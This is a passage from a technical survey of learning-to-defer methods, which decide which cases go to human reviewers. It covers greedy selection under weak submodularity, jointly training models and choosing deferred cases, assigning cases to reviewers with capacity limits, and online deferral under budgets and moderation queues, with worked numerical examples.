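At rank 100, residual random greedy has a guarantee of one ninth, about four times the plain algorithm's 0.028. Its worst case may not be better, though, because the plain algorithm's true worst case lies somewhere between 0.028 and 0.374. The example puts the plain algorithm below one ninth only from a rank of about 1,257. An organisation with a few dozen review places a day therefore has little reason to abandon the plain algorithm because of this result, while one that fills thousands of places at once should take it more seriously.

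The specialist example shows how randomness helps. In the first round, the list contains eight routine cases and 92 ordinary ones, so the random pick is an ordinary case 92% of the time. Once the set contains seven ordinary cases, a background case for any specialist who is still free adds slightly more than 1 and replaces that specialist's routine case on the list. By then the algorithm will usually have used up at most two of the eight specialists.

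Because residual random greedy is random, its guarantee applies to the average over many runs, and a single run can do worse. Randomness also isn't needed when the objective is exactly submodular. At $\gamma=1$, the plain algorithm guarantees one half, while the formula for residual random greedy gives only one quarter. But the plain algorithm's proven guarantee falls quickly as $\gamma$ drops below 1. At rank 100, it is 0.26 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.11 for $\gamma=0.98$. Loose constants in the proof probably explain some of that fall, because the example that Zhang and colleagues use does little harm to the algorithm's performance when $\gamma$ is so close to 1.

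Chen and colleagues compared the plain greedy algorithm with residual random greedy on regression with simulated data, choosing frames to summarise a video, and finding the parts of a gene sequence that mark where cells cut it. All of these tasks had matroid constraints. The two algorithms performed about equally, and the plain one did better in many instances. Because residual random greedy is the plain algorithm with some randomness added, Chen and colleagues take their theorem as evidence that the plain algorithm works on most problems not designed to defeat it. That seems reasonable, but none of the experiments involved human review, where a background case could quite plausibly make other reviews more useful.

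Later work has improved on one ninth. *Two-Sided Weak Submodularity for Matroid Constrained Optimization and Regression* (2021) gives residual random greedy a guarantee of $\gamma/(\gamma+\beta)$, where $\beta$ is not the estimation error above but a second parameter for how much value is lost when items are removed. At $\gamma=0.5$ this is better than one ninth whenever $\beta$ is below 4. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 algorithm, based on randomly timed exchanges of items, whose guarantee at $\gamma=0.5$ comes arbitrarily close to 0.24 for any rank. If an organisation can compute the value of a set before review starts, it can run several of these algorithms and use the set with the highest value. The result is at least as good as the best of their separate guarantees.

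## The case for choosing the reviewed cases and the model together

If an organisation can retrain its model, sending a case to human review changes which model is best for the remaining cases, and so changes the gain from every other review. Ranking cases by expected gain doesn't account for this, because it measures the gains on a model fitted to every case, including those that people will decide. The argument for choosing the cases and the model together is that such a ranking can put the wrong cases at the top.

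Suppose a model scores four posts by multiplying a single feature $x$ by a weight $w$. Three ordinary posts have $x=1$ and a correct score of 1. The fourth has $x=4$ and a correct score of −4. Least squares on all four gives $w\approx-0.68$, with a squared error of 2.84 on each ordinary post and 1.60 on the fourth, or 10.1 in total. A reviewer who never errs can take one post. Ranking the posts by error sends the reviewer an ordinary post, which leaves a loss of 7.3 without retraining. Sending the fourth post and retraining would give $w=1$, which fits the other three exactly and leaves no loss. The ranking misses the fourth post because including it in the fit moved the weight enough to make its error smaller than the others.

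The alternating method of Okati and colleagues has the same problem. After it sets aside an ordinary post and retrains, the weight is −0.78 and the ordinary posts still have the largest errors, so it makes the same choice again and stops at a loss of 7.1. A greedy algorithm that refits the model for every candidate finds the fourth post, because it compares the losses after retraining.

### Ridge regression with a reviewer

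De, Koley and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their model is ridge regression, which predicts a number $w\cdot x$ from a list of features $x$ and adds a penalty for large weights. Let $c_i$ be the reviewer's expected squared error on training case $i$. The task is to choose the weights $w$ and a set $S$ of at most $k$ cases to minimise

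$$\sum_{i\in S}c_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\big[(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2\big].$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies once for each case the model keeps. For any given $S$, the best weights have an exact formula:

$$w(S)=\Big(\sum_{i\notin S}\big(x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I\big)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\notin S}y_ix_i .$$

Training is therefore easy once the cases are chosen. The remaining task is to find the set $S$ with the lowest total loss at these weights, $L(S)$.

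De and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard using a special case. If the reviewer never errs and there is no penalty, the first sum disappears and the task is to discard $k$ cases so that a linear model fits the rest as well as possible. Statisticians call this robust least squares. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard, and any fast method for the review problem would also solve it.

Classification is no easier. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) shows that learning the best pair of linear classifier and linear router is computationally hard too.

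In each round, the greedy algorithm refits the model once for every case still assigned to the model, leaving that case out, then defers the case whose removal gives the lowest total loss. In a longer version of the same paper, De, Okati and colleagues (2019) estimate that the number of operations grows as $kd^2N^2$ for $k$ deferrals and $N$ training cases with $d$ features each. With 20,000 training posts, 50 features and 4,000 deferrals, that is about $4\times10^{15}$ operations, or 11 hours at 100 billion a second. De, Okati and colleagues acknowledge the quadratic growth and suggest adapting algorithms that read the data as a stream.

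### What the guarantee assumes about reviewers

The guarantee requires every deferral to lower the loss. De and colleagues ensure this with two conditions. For some number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, every case must satisfy

$$c_i<\theta y_i^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda>\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\max_j\|x_j\|^2 .$$

The first limits the reviewer's error and the second sets a minimum penalty on the model. To see why they are enough, consider the lowest loss the model could have on case $i$ if developers fitted it to that case alone:

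$$\min_w\big[(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2\big]=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\|x_i\|^2}\,y_i^2 .$$

The second condition makes this larger than $\theta y_i^2$, and the first condition makes $\theta y_i^2$ larger than $c_i$. A model that also has to fit other cases can't do better on case $i$ than a model fitted to case $i$ alone. So deferring case $i$ reduces the total, whatever other cases people are reviewing.

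These conditions exclude much of the problem of fallible reviewers. They also link the reviewer's skill to the model in an odd way, since a larger reviewer error requires a larger $\theta$, which requires a heavier penalty on the model. At $\theta=0.5$, the penalty is so heavy that a model fitted to a single case would predict less than half the correct value.

De and colleagues point out that the reviewer can still be less accurate than the model on a deferred case, because the objective counts the penalty as part of the model's loss. Suppose there is one case with $x=1$ and $y=1$, $\lambda=0.5$, and a reviewer whose expected squared error is 0.30. The best weight is 2/3, which gives the model a squared error of 0.11, but the penalty adds 0.22 and brings its loss to 0.33. Because 0.33 exceeds the reviewer's 0.30, the algorithm defers the case and nearly triples the squared error. An organisation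 wouldn't notice this from the training objective, which improves with every deferral.

The first condition also fails for any case with a correct score of 0, since no error can be less than 0. This matters for the medical data in the experiments, where a score of 0 means the disease is absent. Developers could shift all the scores upwards before training, but this would change the problem because ridge regression penalises the weights needed to predict the larger numbers.

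The hardness proof uses a special case with no penalty, which violates the second condition. The NP-hardness result therefore doesn't directly apply to the problems the guarantee covers, though they are probably hard as well.

### A guarantee on the logarithm of the loss

De and colleagues apply the greedy algorithm to $F(S)=-\log L(S)$ rather than to the loss itself. The logarithm doesn't change which case is best in any round. It helps the proof because the loss at the best weights equals one determinant divided by another, so its logarithm is the difference between two log-determinants. Under the two conditions, both log-determinants are submodular.

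The difference of two submodular functions need not be submodular. De and colleagues therefore use a weaker property called $\alpha$-submodularity. Whenever $S$ is contained in $T$ and case $i$ lies outside $T$,

$$F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\big[F(T\cup\{i\})-F(T)\big].$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary submodularity, and at $\alpha=0.5$ the gain from a case can at most double as the set grows. The property implies weak submodularity with $\gamma\ge1-\alpha$. Each case in a group added one at a time contributes at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times what it would alone, so the separate gains sum to at least $1-\alpha$ times the joint gain.

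Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez (2018), in *Non-submodular Function Maximization subject to a Matroid Constraint, with Applications*, prove that the greedy algorithm then attains at least a fraction

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{-1}$$

of the best value. This fraction is never more than one half. It holds for any matroid constraint, including quotas for individual reviewers. For a single cap, the bound $1-e^{-\gamma}$ from the previous section is always better, and it would have given 63% at $\alpha=0$.

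A guarantee stated as a fraction of a logarithm is hard to interpret. Suppose the fraction is one half and the best possible loss is 0.01. The negative natural logarithm of 0.01 is about 4.6, and half of that corresponds to a loss of 0.1. So the guarantee, as stated, permits a loss ten times the best possible.

The guarantee also depends on the units. If the organisation multiplies all its scores by 10, squared errors grow by a factor of 100 and the best loss becomes 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the guarantee then requires the algorithm to find the best set exactly. If the organisation multiplies the scores by 10 again, the best loss becomes 100, but the guarantee would require a loss of at most 10, which is impossible.

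The theorem covers the impossible case. Its third condition is that the reviewer's errors over all training cases add up to at least 1, which De and colleagues note can always be achieved by rescaling the data. But together with the other conditions, this keeps the total loss at 1 or above for every set. Minus the logarithm of the loss is then zero or negative, and half of a negative number is larger than the number itself. Read literally, the theorem therefore implies that the greedy algorithm does better than the best possible set.

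The result makes sense if the fraction applies to the improvement over full automation. Let $L_0$ be the loss when the model decides everything, $L^*$ the lowest loss any allowed set can reach, and $r$ the guaranteed fraction. Then the greedy algorithm's loss is at most

$$L_0^{\,1-r}\,(L^*)^{\,r},$$

which no longer depends on the units. With a loss of 1,000 under full automation, a best loss of 10 and $r=\tfrac12$, the algorithm could still end up at 100.

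In practice $r$ is far below one half, because nobody knows $\alpha$ and the published upper limit on it is extremely loose. The theorem's lower limit on $1-\alpha$ is the smaller of two ratios. In one of them, the numerator is the smallest proportional improvement that a single deferral could make, which is at most about $1/N$. The denominator compares determinants for models with one and two cases left, and it is at least $(d-1)\log 2$, because the penalty term doubles in every direction when a second case is added. The limit on $1-\alpha$ can therefore be no higher than about

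$$\frac{1}{N(d-1)\log 2}.$$

With 320 training images and 50 features, roughly the size of the medical experiments, this is 0.00009. In the example above, the algorithm would be guaranteed only to lower the loss from 1,000 to about 999.6, even though a loss of 10 was possible. De and colleagues call for tighter bounds on $\alpha$ to better explain the algorithm's performance. Until someone finds them, the evidence for this method is experimental.

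### How the greedy algorithm did in experiments

In synthetic experiments, De and colleagues generated points along an S-shaped curve, only part of which a straight line can fit. As the review budget grew, the algorithm left the model the points where the relationship was closest to linear and sent the rest to human reviewers.

De and colleagues then used four real datasets. One is the collection of hate-speech tweets described earlier, with the crowdworkers' severity scores. The conference version used 1,000 of the roughly 25,000 tweets because two of the competing algorithms were too slow for the full set. The other three datasets each contain 400 or 500 eye images, which a single expert scored for retinal haemorrhage, drusen (yellow deposits under the retina) or swelling. The researchers trained on 80% of each dataset and measured squared error on the rest.

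The most informative comparison is between the greedy algorithm and the fixed-model ranking by expected gain, because it tests what joint selection adds. The other competitors were an iterative method for differences of submodular functions, the distorted greedy algorithm and, in the longer version, a form of robust regression that discards the cases the model fits worst. The greedy algorithm had a lower error than all of them at most budgets, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

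The exceptions are important for organisations with few reviewers. In the conference version, the fixed-model ranking and the distorted greedy algorithm were sometimes slightly better when people reviewed only a few cases. A plausible reason is that removing a handful of cases barely changes the model, so joint selection has little advantage. In the longer version, the error stopped falling once people took about 30% of cases.

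In the medical experiments, De and colleagues treated the expert's recorded score as the correct answer and simulated the reviewer by drawing scores at random around it, rather than using a second doctor. In the conference version, the simulated reviewer was right 90% of the time and otherwise one point off. The longer version used much weaker reviewers. For a healthy eye in the haemorrhage data, its settings imply a reviewer who is right about 43% of the time on average. For the tweets, the correct score was the crowdworkers' average and the reviewer was one of those crowdworkers picked at random, so human error there measures only disagreement among crowdworkers.

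De and colleagues also varied the quality of the reviewers. On synthetic data, the error fell steadily with more deferrals when reviewers were accurate, but deferral didn't help when they were poor. On the eye images, they made the reviewer nearly perfect on a chosen share of cases and unreliable on the rest. The error fell with more deferrals until the share deferred equaled the share the reviewer judged reliably, and then it rose.

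This U-shaped curve follows from the conditions of the theorem. The training objective falls with every deferral, so the algorithm always uses its whole budget, even when the later reviews make predictions worse. De and colleagues say that accuracy may be higher with fewer deferrals than the budget allows. An organisation can find the lowest point of the curve by testing several budgets on cases held out from training, if it has human decisions for those cases.

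### Separating the benefit from the human error

*Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020) extends the approach to classifiers and handles fallible reviewers better. It covers convex margin-based classifiers, which compute a score for each case and use its sign as the label. Their loss falls as the score moves further towards the correct side. The paper shows that choosing the classifier and the deferred cases together is again NP-hard, and derives a guarantee for support vector machines.

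Let the labels be $y=1$ and $y=-1$. With the same kind of penalty as in the ridge problem, the lowest loss a support vector machine can reach on a set of cases $T$ is

$$A(T)=\min_{w,b}\sum_{i\in T}\big[\lambda\|w\|^2+\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)\big].$$

The number $b$, called the offset, shifts all the scores up or down. If people take the set $S$ out of all the cases $V$, the total loss is $A(V\setminus S)$ plus the reviewer's expected losses on $S$. Subtracting this total from the loss under full automation, $A(V)$, gives the value of the deferrals:

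$$\underbrace{A(V)-A(V\setminus S)}_{g(S)}-\underbrace{\sum_{i\in S}c_i}_{c(S)} .$$

The benefit $g$ is the reduction in the model's loss when it no longer has to handle the deferred cases and can refit to the others. $g$ never decreases as $S$ grows, because each case adds a non-negative amount to the model's loss. The cost $c$ is additive. The distorted greedy algorithm needs this form, so the guarantee from the previous section applies.

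The split has two advantages over the ridge result. It involves no logarithm, so its guarantee applies to the loss itself. It also places no upper limit on the reviewer's errors, because a case the reviewer handles badly simply has a high cost. The distorted greedy algorithm can skip such a case and leave part of the budget unused, while the ridge algorithm always uses all of it.

The guarantee is still only as good as the bound on $\gamma$, and with an offset $\gamma$ can be zero. Suppose five patients have identical features, three of them ill and two healthy. The model must give all five the same score, and its lowest total loss works out at twice the size of the smaller group, which is 4. Deferring one ill patient leaves two of each, and the loss is still 4. Deferring two ill patients leaves one ill and two healthy, and the loss falls to 2. The separate gains are zero while the joint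 gain is 2, so $\gamma=0$ and the guarantee is empty. Any positive bound for a model with an offset therefore has to assume something about the data. (The algorithm itself does well here if reviewers don't err. It defers the two healthy patients, each of whom lowers the loss by 2.)

Without an offset, $\gamma$ has a positive lower bound that depends only on the penalty and the size of the features. For $\lambda=1$ and feature lists of length at most 1, the paper's bound is $\gamma\ge0.067$, which guarantees the algorithm only about 6% of the best set's benefit, minus the reviewer's full loss on that set. Suppose the best set has a benefit of 10 and a reviewer loss of 1, for a net value of 9. The guaranteed value is then about $0.6-1$, which is negative. The guarantee is positive only if the reviewer's loss on the best set is less than about a fifteenth of the benefit.

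A short argument gives a higher lower bound on $\gamma$ for the objective as written above. At $\lambda=1$, no choice of weights can bring the model's loss on a case below 0.75, so removing any single case lowers the total by at least 0.75. The best weights for any set of cases have length at most ½. If developers removed a group of cases, refitted the model, and then put the group back without changing the weights, each case would add at most $0.25+1.5=1.75$. Removing the group therefore lowers the total by at most 1.75 per case. The gains from removing each case separately add up to at least $0.75/1.75$ of the gain from removing them together, so $\gamma\ge0.75/1.75\approx0.43$. This raises the guaranteed value in the example to about 2.5 out of 9.

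This improvement is of limited use because it requires a penalty so heavy that the model barely learns and wouldn't be worth deploying. Its loss on a case can't fall below 0.75, compared with a loss of 1 for a model with all its weights at zero. A penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ would let the model separate the classes properly, but the same argument then guarantees only $\gamma\ge0.0001$.

The experimental results are more encouraging. In the published version, De, Okati and colleagues (2021) report that classifiers trained for a given level of automation can outperform both classifiers trained for full automation and humans working alone. The real data were three sets of retinal images, again with simulated expert scores. However, a router that ranks the outputs of a fixed model can often outperform both too. To support joint selection, the jointly trained classifiers would need to outperform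 such a router at the same review budget.

### From training cases to new ones

The guarantees cover only the training cases. The greedy algorithm, like the threshold rule of Okati and colleagues, needs information that isn't available for a new case, so De and colleagues also fit a separate router that learns to distinguish the deferred training cases from the others using only their features. No theorem in either line of work bounds the error that this step adds.

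Choosing the reviewed cases and the model together adds more when the difficult cases look different from the rest. In the drusen data, for example, two eyes both had a score of 0. One had no yellow spots, and the algorithm left it to the model. The other had yellow spots caused by diabetes, which a simple model could easily mistake for drusen, and the algorithm deferred it to a doctor. A router can learn to send images with yellow spots to a doctor. But if two training images have nearly the same features and the algorithm deferred only one, perhaps because that one was mislabelled, the router has no clear difference between them to learn from.

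The choice of router noticeably affected the results. The conference version used the simplest one, which finds the training case most similar to the new case and copies its assignment. The longer version compared this with logistic regression and a small neural network. On the real data, logistic regression was best, the neural network was close behind, and copying the nearest case was worst. On the synthetic S-shaped data, copying the nearest case and the neural network both beat logistic regression at most budgets. This would be expected if the algorithm deferred both ends of the curve, since a linear router can't easily select both ends and leave out the middle.

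Joint selection makes router mistakes increase the loss more. In the four-post example, the model trained on everything had a squared error of 1.60 on the fourth post. The retrained model has $w=1$ and was not fitted to any such post. If the router leaves a similar one with the model, the prediction is 4, the correct score is −4, and the squared error is 64. That is six times the original model's total loss on all four posts. An organisation with an unreliable router may be better off with a model trained on all the cases, which is at least mediocre everywhere.

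The router also has to stay within the review budget. De and colleagues give a proof that, if new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, the nearest-case router will on average defer the same share of new cases as was deferred in training. The proof assumes that every deferred training case is as likely as any other training case to be the nearest one to a new case. That would be true if the algorithm had picked cases at random, but it tends to pick unusual ones, which have few neighbours and so are the nearest match for more of the new cases.

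For example, suppose nine training cases fall uniformly at random along a line from 0 to 1, and the algorithm defers the two at the ends, which are 22% of the training cases. On average, neighbouring cases are 0.1 apart and the end cases are 0.1 from the edges, so each end case is the nearest training case to any new case within a stretch of about 0.15. The router therefore defers about 30% of new cases. The excess is small if the deferred cases form one large block, but it could matter if many of them are isolated. With logistic regression or a neural network, developers can adjust the router's cut-off on held-out data until the share of deferred cases fits the budget.

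*Who Should Predict?* avoids the separate fitting step by restricting the router from the start. Both the classifier and the router must be linear functions of the features, so the trained pair can be applied directly to new cases. The paper writes the training problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier errs on case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the router defers the case and 0 otherwise. The classifier's contribution to the loss is then $t_i(1-r_i)$, a product that would make the problem quadratic. A standard technique replaces the product with a new variable that must be at least $t_i-r_i$ and at least 0. Minimising the loss makes this variable equal to the product.

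A solver that runs to completion finds the pair with the fewest training errors, so there is no approximation factor. The problem is computationally hard, however, and the running time can grow very quickly with the number of cases. The paper concentrates on linear models partly because labelling large datasets for deferral is expensive, and an exact solution is more realistic on small datasets. That solution is exact only for the training data, and with few cases and many features, the pair may do much worse on new cases.

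Both approaches also require information about how reviewers perform on the training cases. De and colleagues assume that the human error is known for each case, and list this as a limitation. They suggest a system that learns the reviewers' errors as it operates, which would have to send reviewers some cases mainly to measure their performance. They also say that the method still needs to be tested in a real application, with actual reviewers handling the deferrals.

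## The case for treating review as capacity that is used up over time

A cut-off set in advance doesn't adjust to how busy the reviewers are. Suppose a platform's moderators can check 100 posts a day, and the platform sets the cut-off so that 100 posts exceed it on an average day. If 150 posts exceed it one day, 50 must wait until the next, when many people will already have seen them. If only 60 do, the moderators have time for 40 more but receive none. The argument for treating review as capacity is that sending a case to a reviewer uses time the reviewer could have spent on another case. The value of that time depends on the reviewer and how much work is already waiting, so the right cut-off changes during the day.

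### Matching cases to reviewers

Differences between reviewers matter even when all the cases arrive together. Write $g_{ij}$ for the expected gain if reviewer $j$ takes case $i$, and $C_j$ for the number of cases that reviewer $j$ can take. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if reviewer $j$ takes case $i$ and 0 otherwise. The task is

$$\max_z\ \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,z_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j z_{ij}\le 1\ \text{for each case},\qquad \sum_i z_{ij}\le C_j\ \text{for each reviewer}.$$

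This is an assignment problem. Its constraints don't form a matroid, so the guarantees for greedy selection under quotas don't apply, but with additive gains they aren't needed. If $z_{ij}$ may take fractional values, the problem becomes a linear programme that always has an optimal solution in whole numbers, which standard algorithms find quickly.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have time for one case.

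| Case | Gain if Anna reviews it | Gain if Ben reviews it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Anna is the better reviewer on both. If case 1 arrives first and goes to the best reviewer who is free, Anna takes it and Ben gets case 2, for a total gain of 0.47. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Anna would have gained 0.80. Filling the places in order of arrival uses up Anna's time on a case that Ben could have handled almost as well. (The greedy algorithm makes the same mistake, because 0.42 is the largest gain in the table.)

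Subtracting a price for Anna's time from the value of each case she reviews corrects this. At a price of 0.10, case 1 is worth 0.32 with Anna and 0.40 with Ben, so it goes to Ben, while case 2 is worth 0.30 with Anna and still goes to her. Any price between 0.02 and 0.35 gives the same assignment. Linear programming duality guarantees that such prices exist for every batch. If $\lambda_j$ is the price of reviewer $j$'s time, each case goes to the reviewer with the largest $g_{ij}-\lambda_j$, or stays with the model if all of these are negative. The threshold rule is the special case with a single reviewer, where the price is the cut-off.

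### DeCCaF

Solving the assignment problem requires an estimate of how each reviewer would do on each case, but most organisations have only one reviewer's decision for each past case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system called DeCCaF to work with such data. A classifier estimates the probability of each label. A second model, the expertise model, uses the features of a case and the identity of a reviewer to predict whether that reviewer would be right. One expertise model covers the whole team, so a pattern that appears in several reviewers' decisions can improve the predictions for a reviewer with few decisions. A solver then assigns each batch of cases to maximise the expected number of correct decisions within each person's workload limit. Only the solver uses these limits, so a manager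 can change them daily without retraining the models.

Alves and colleagues deliberately train the classifier separately from the rest of the system. They argue that because jointly trained classifiers do poorly on the cases meant for people, a system that relies on one is fragile when people are absent. That is a good argument against joint training in an organisation whose staffing varies from week to week.

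The DeCCaF experiments used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF distributed these alerts among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. Each analyst's probability of error depended on the application's features and the alert model's score, and training used about 2,900 decisions per analyst. The experiments covered six settings, combining two alert rates with three weights for a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. Each setting was run with 25 variations in the training data and the analysts' limits.

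The main competitor was a one-vs-all method with a separate model for each analyst. It sends each alert to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next-best one if that analyst has no capacity left. In the setting with the lower alert rate and the middle cost ratio, the average cost per 100 alerts was 3.4 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with the one-vs-all method, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 with the classifier alone. Across all six settings, DeCCaF lowered the cost by 8.4% on average, and it was significantly better than the one-vs-all method in five. In the sixth, where the expertise model ranked the analysts' probabilities of being right slightly less accurately than chance, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

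The comparison changes both the expertise model and the way places are filled, so it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from solving the assignment problem. It also doesn't test what happens when review is scarce, because the analysts had to take about nine tenths of the alerts and the classifier had to take the rest. The main decision was therefore which analyst should see each alert, with little choice about whether any analyst should.

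DeCCaF's objective has a fault that matters once reviewers have limits. To account for costs, training gives each missed fraud a weight of 1 and each false alarm a smaller weight, such as 0.057. For an application with fraud probability $p$, the output for a reviewer then estimates

$$1-\frac{\text{expected cost of the reviewer's error}}{p+0.057\,(1-p)}.$$

For any one application, the denominator is the same for every reviewer, so these outputs rank the reviewers correctly. But the solver adds outputs across applications, where the denominators differ. The denominator is about 0.53 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.066 at $p=0.01$, so raising the output by 0.1 saves 0.053 on the first application and 0.0066 on the second. The solver counts both increases equally. Multiplying each output by its denominator before solving would fix this.

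Alves and colleagues use constraint programming, which is more general than the problem requires. They note that solution times can grow exponentially, and they found no significant improvement from running the solver for more than 60 seconds. With only a limit per reviewer and one decision-maker per case as constraints, a minimum-cost flow algorithm would find the exact optimum in polynomial time.

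They also warn that sending the hardest cases to the best analyst lowers that analyst's measured accuracy, which employers often use in performance reviews. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also supply fresh data on how analysts' abilities change.

### Learning abilities while cases arrive

Unlike DeCCaF, which learns from a fixed history, the method in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) starts with no history and learns from each outcome as it comes in. The agents can be people or AI models. Each agent $a$ has a target share $\alpha_a$ of the tasks, and the shares sum to 1. Wu, Kher and Smyth prove that the best policy gives each task to the agent with the largest $\mu_a(x)-\lambda_a$, where $\mu_a(x)$ is the probability that agent $a$ is right on a task with features $x$.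 This is the pricing rule from the example of Anna and Ben, applied to an endless stream of tasks.

At the start, both the abilities and the prices are unknown. The algorithm estimates the abilities from past outcomes and replaces the price with $\eta Q_a$, where $\eta$ is a constant and $Q_a$ is a running count of how far the agent is above its share:

$$Q_a\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(Q_a+\mathbb{1}[a\text{ takes the task}]-\alpha_a,\ 0\big).$$

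If Anna's share is 30%, each task she takes adds 0.7 to her count, and each task that goes elsewhere lowers it by 0.3, but never below zero. If all counts are zero and she takes a task, then at $\eta=0.5$ her score on the next task is 0.35 lower, so she gets that task only if she is much more likely to be right than her colleagues.

The guarantee limits regret, the number of extra errors a learning policy makes compared with the best policy that already knows the agents' abilities. After $T$ tasks, the regret is at most $\eta T$ plus the regret of the method that learns the abilities. With $A$ agents, no agent exceeds its share by more than $A(1+1/\eta)+2$ tasks. A smaller $\eta$ therefore improves the accuracy guarantee but loosens the limits on agents' shares. Wu and colleagues used $\eta=0.5$ in their experiments, which keeps each of two agents within 8 tasks of its share however long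 the stream is. But the regret bound then allows an extra error on every second task, so it guarantees very little. For 10,000 tasks, $\eta=0.014$ would reduce the first part of the bound to about 141 errors and allow an agent to exceed its share by about 145 tasks.

The experimental results were much better than the bound at $\eta=0.5$ suggests. On eight datasets with two agents, the error rate was between 0.6 and 10.7 percentage points lower than with random assignment in the same shares. In one test, two classifiers had learned to detect tumours from different hospitals' images, and each had an error rate of 31% at a third hospital. With equal shares, their combined error rate was roughly 23%.

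Most of the agents were AI models. The one test with a real person paired a single annotator with an image classifier and lowered the error rate by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Its 2,000 tasks were 200 images repeated ten times, so the test is weak evidence about how fast a system can learn a reviewer's strengths on new cases.

The fixed shares also helped the algorithm learn. Every agent keeps receiving tasks, so the system keeps getting feedback on all of them. A rule that relied on its current estimates therefore did about as well as one that deliberately explored. A review budget that only sets a maximum lacks this benefit, because the system may stop consulting a reviewer after a few unlucky results. Collecting tasks into batches of 100 and solving each batch as an assignment problem lowered the error a little further but made answers slower.

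Review teams also gain and lose members. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a changing pool of experts who may be wrong and cost something to consult. With a fixed pool, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, a standard problem in which a system sees some features, picks one of several options and learns only how well that option did. The options here are the labels the system could assign and the experts it could consult.

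### A total budget for the whole period

Some organisations have a fixed sum for expert advice instead of a quota for each reviewer. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a contextual bandit with two options, the model and a human. The model is frozen and free to use. The cost of consulting the human may vary from case to case, and the total over $T$ cases can't exceed a budget $B$. The human can be less accurate than the model, and the system has to learn how accurate each one is.

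How quickly an organisation learns the model's quality depends on which results it can observe. If it sees only the result of the decision it took, it must let the model decide some cases. Sometimes it can also score the model's answer when a human decides. An investment firm, for example, can look up what a portfolio it didn't buy would have earned, so it can monitor the model even if humans make every decision. In both situations, Reid and colleagues' algorithm is optimistic. It estimates rewards and costs from past cases, then uses the most favourable values consistent with the data.

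Their benchmark limits the argument against fixed cut-offs. The best possible policy would take the remaining budget into account at every step, but nobody can compute it efficiently, so they compare their algorithm with the best fixed policy that only has to meet the budget on average. Agrawal and Devanur had shown that this fixed policy does at least as well as any policy that always stays within the budget. So if the cases come from a stable source and the accuracies are known, a fixed cut-off can be nearly as good as an adaptive one over a long period.

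A fixed cut-off can exhaust the review budget early if more cases exceed it than forecast. Suppose a firm can afford 1,000 consultations for 10,000 cases and sets the cut-off expecting to defer 10% of them. If 12.5% exceed the cut-off, the budget runs out after 8,000 cases, and the last 2,000 get no review, however serious they are. A system that tracked the remaining budget would have raised the cut-off earlier.

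### When only reviewed cases produce labels

A total budget doesn't account for waiting. Reid and colleagues also assume that the system learns how its automated decisions turned out. In content moderation, it usually learns this only if a person looks at the post, which researchers call selective feedback. The feedback is also delayed, because posts wait in a queue for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model both selective feedback and delay. They cite figures from Facebook for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

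In their model, the AI system sees only a post's type, such as whether it contains a sensitive word. Each post also has a hidden amount of harm per period, which is negative if the post is benign. When a post arrives, the system keeps or removes it and decides whether to add it to the review queue. In each period it also chooses one waiting post for the reviewers, who finish the review with some probability. A finished review reveals the harm without error, corrects the decision if necessary, and adds a label to the training data.

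Let $r$ be the expected loss per period under the best automated decision, and let $\ell$ be the post's lifetime, the number of periods for which people view it. The expected loss is $r\ell$ if nobody reviews the post, but only $rd$ if a reviewer gets to it after $d$ periods.

Suppose one post arrives in every period, all posts are of the same type, and a review takes two periods on average. Ideally, reviewers would check half of the posts as soon as they arrive, which leaves an average loss of $r\ell/2$ per post. With no review, the loss is $r\ell$. Sending every post to review is about as bad in the long run as reviewing none. The queue grows by one post every two periods, so although reviewers are always busy, they soon reach each post only after people have stopped viewing it.

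A fixed cut-off treats all posts of one type alike, so here it has to defer either all of them or none. The example therefore understates how well fixed rules can work. Deferring a random 45% of the posts would work fairly well here, as would reviewing the newest posts first. But the right percentage depends on the numbers of posts and reviewers, and both fluctuate. If half the reviewers are away at the weekend, 45% is far too many.

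Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that needs no forecast. If $Q_k$ posts of type $k$ are waiting, the system adds another one when

$$\beta\,r_k\,\ell_k\ \ge\ Q_k .$$

The left side is the loss that review could prevent, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, and the right side stands in for the delay that another post would cause. With $\beta=0.05$ and a lifetime of 200 periods, the system adds posts with $r=0.5$ if no more than five are waiting, and posts with $r=0.02$ only if none are waiting. Reviewers then take a post of the type whose queue length multiplied by review speed is largest.

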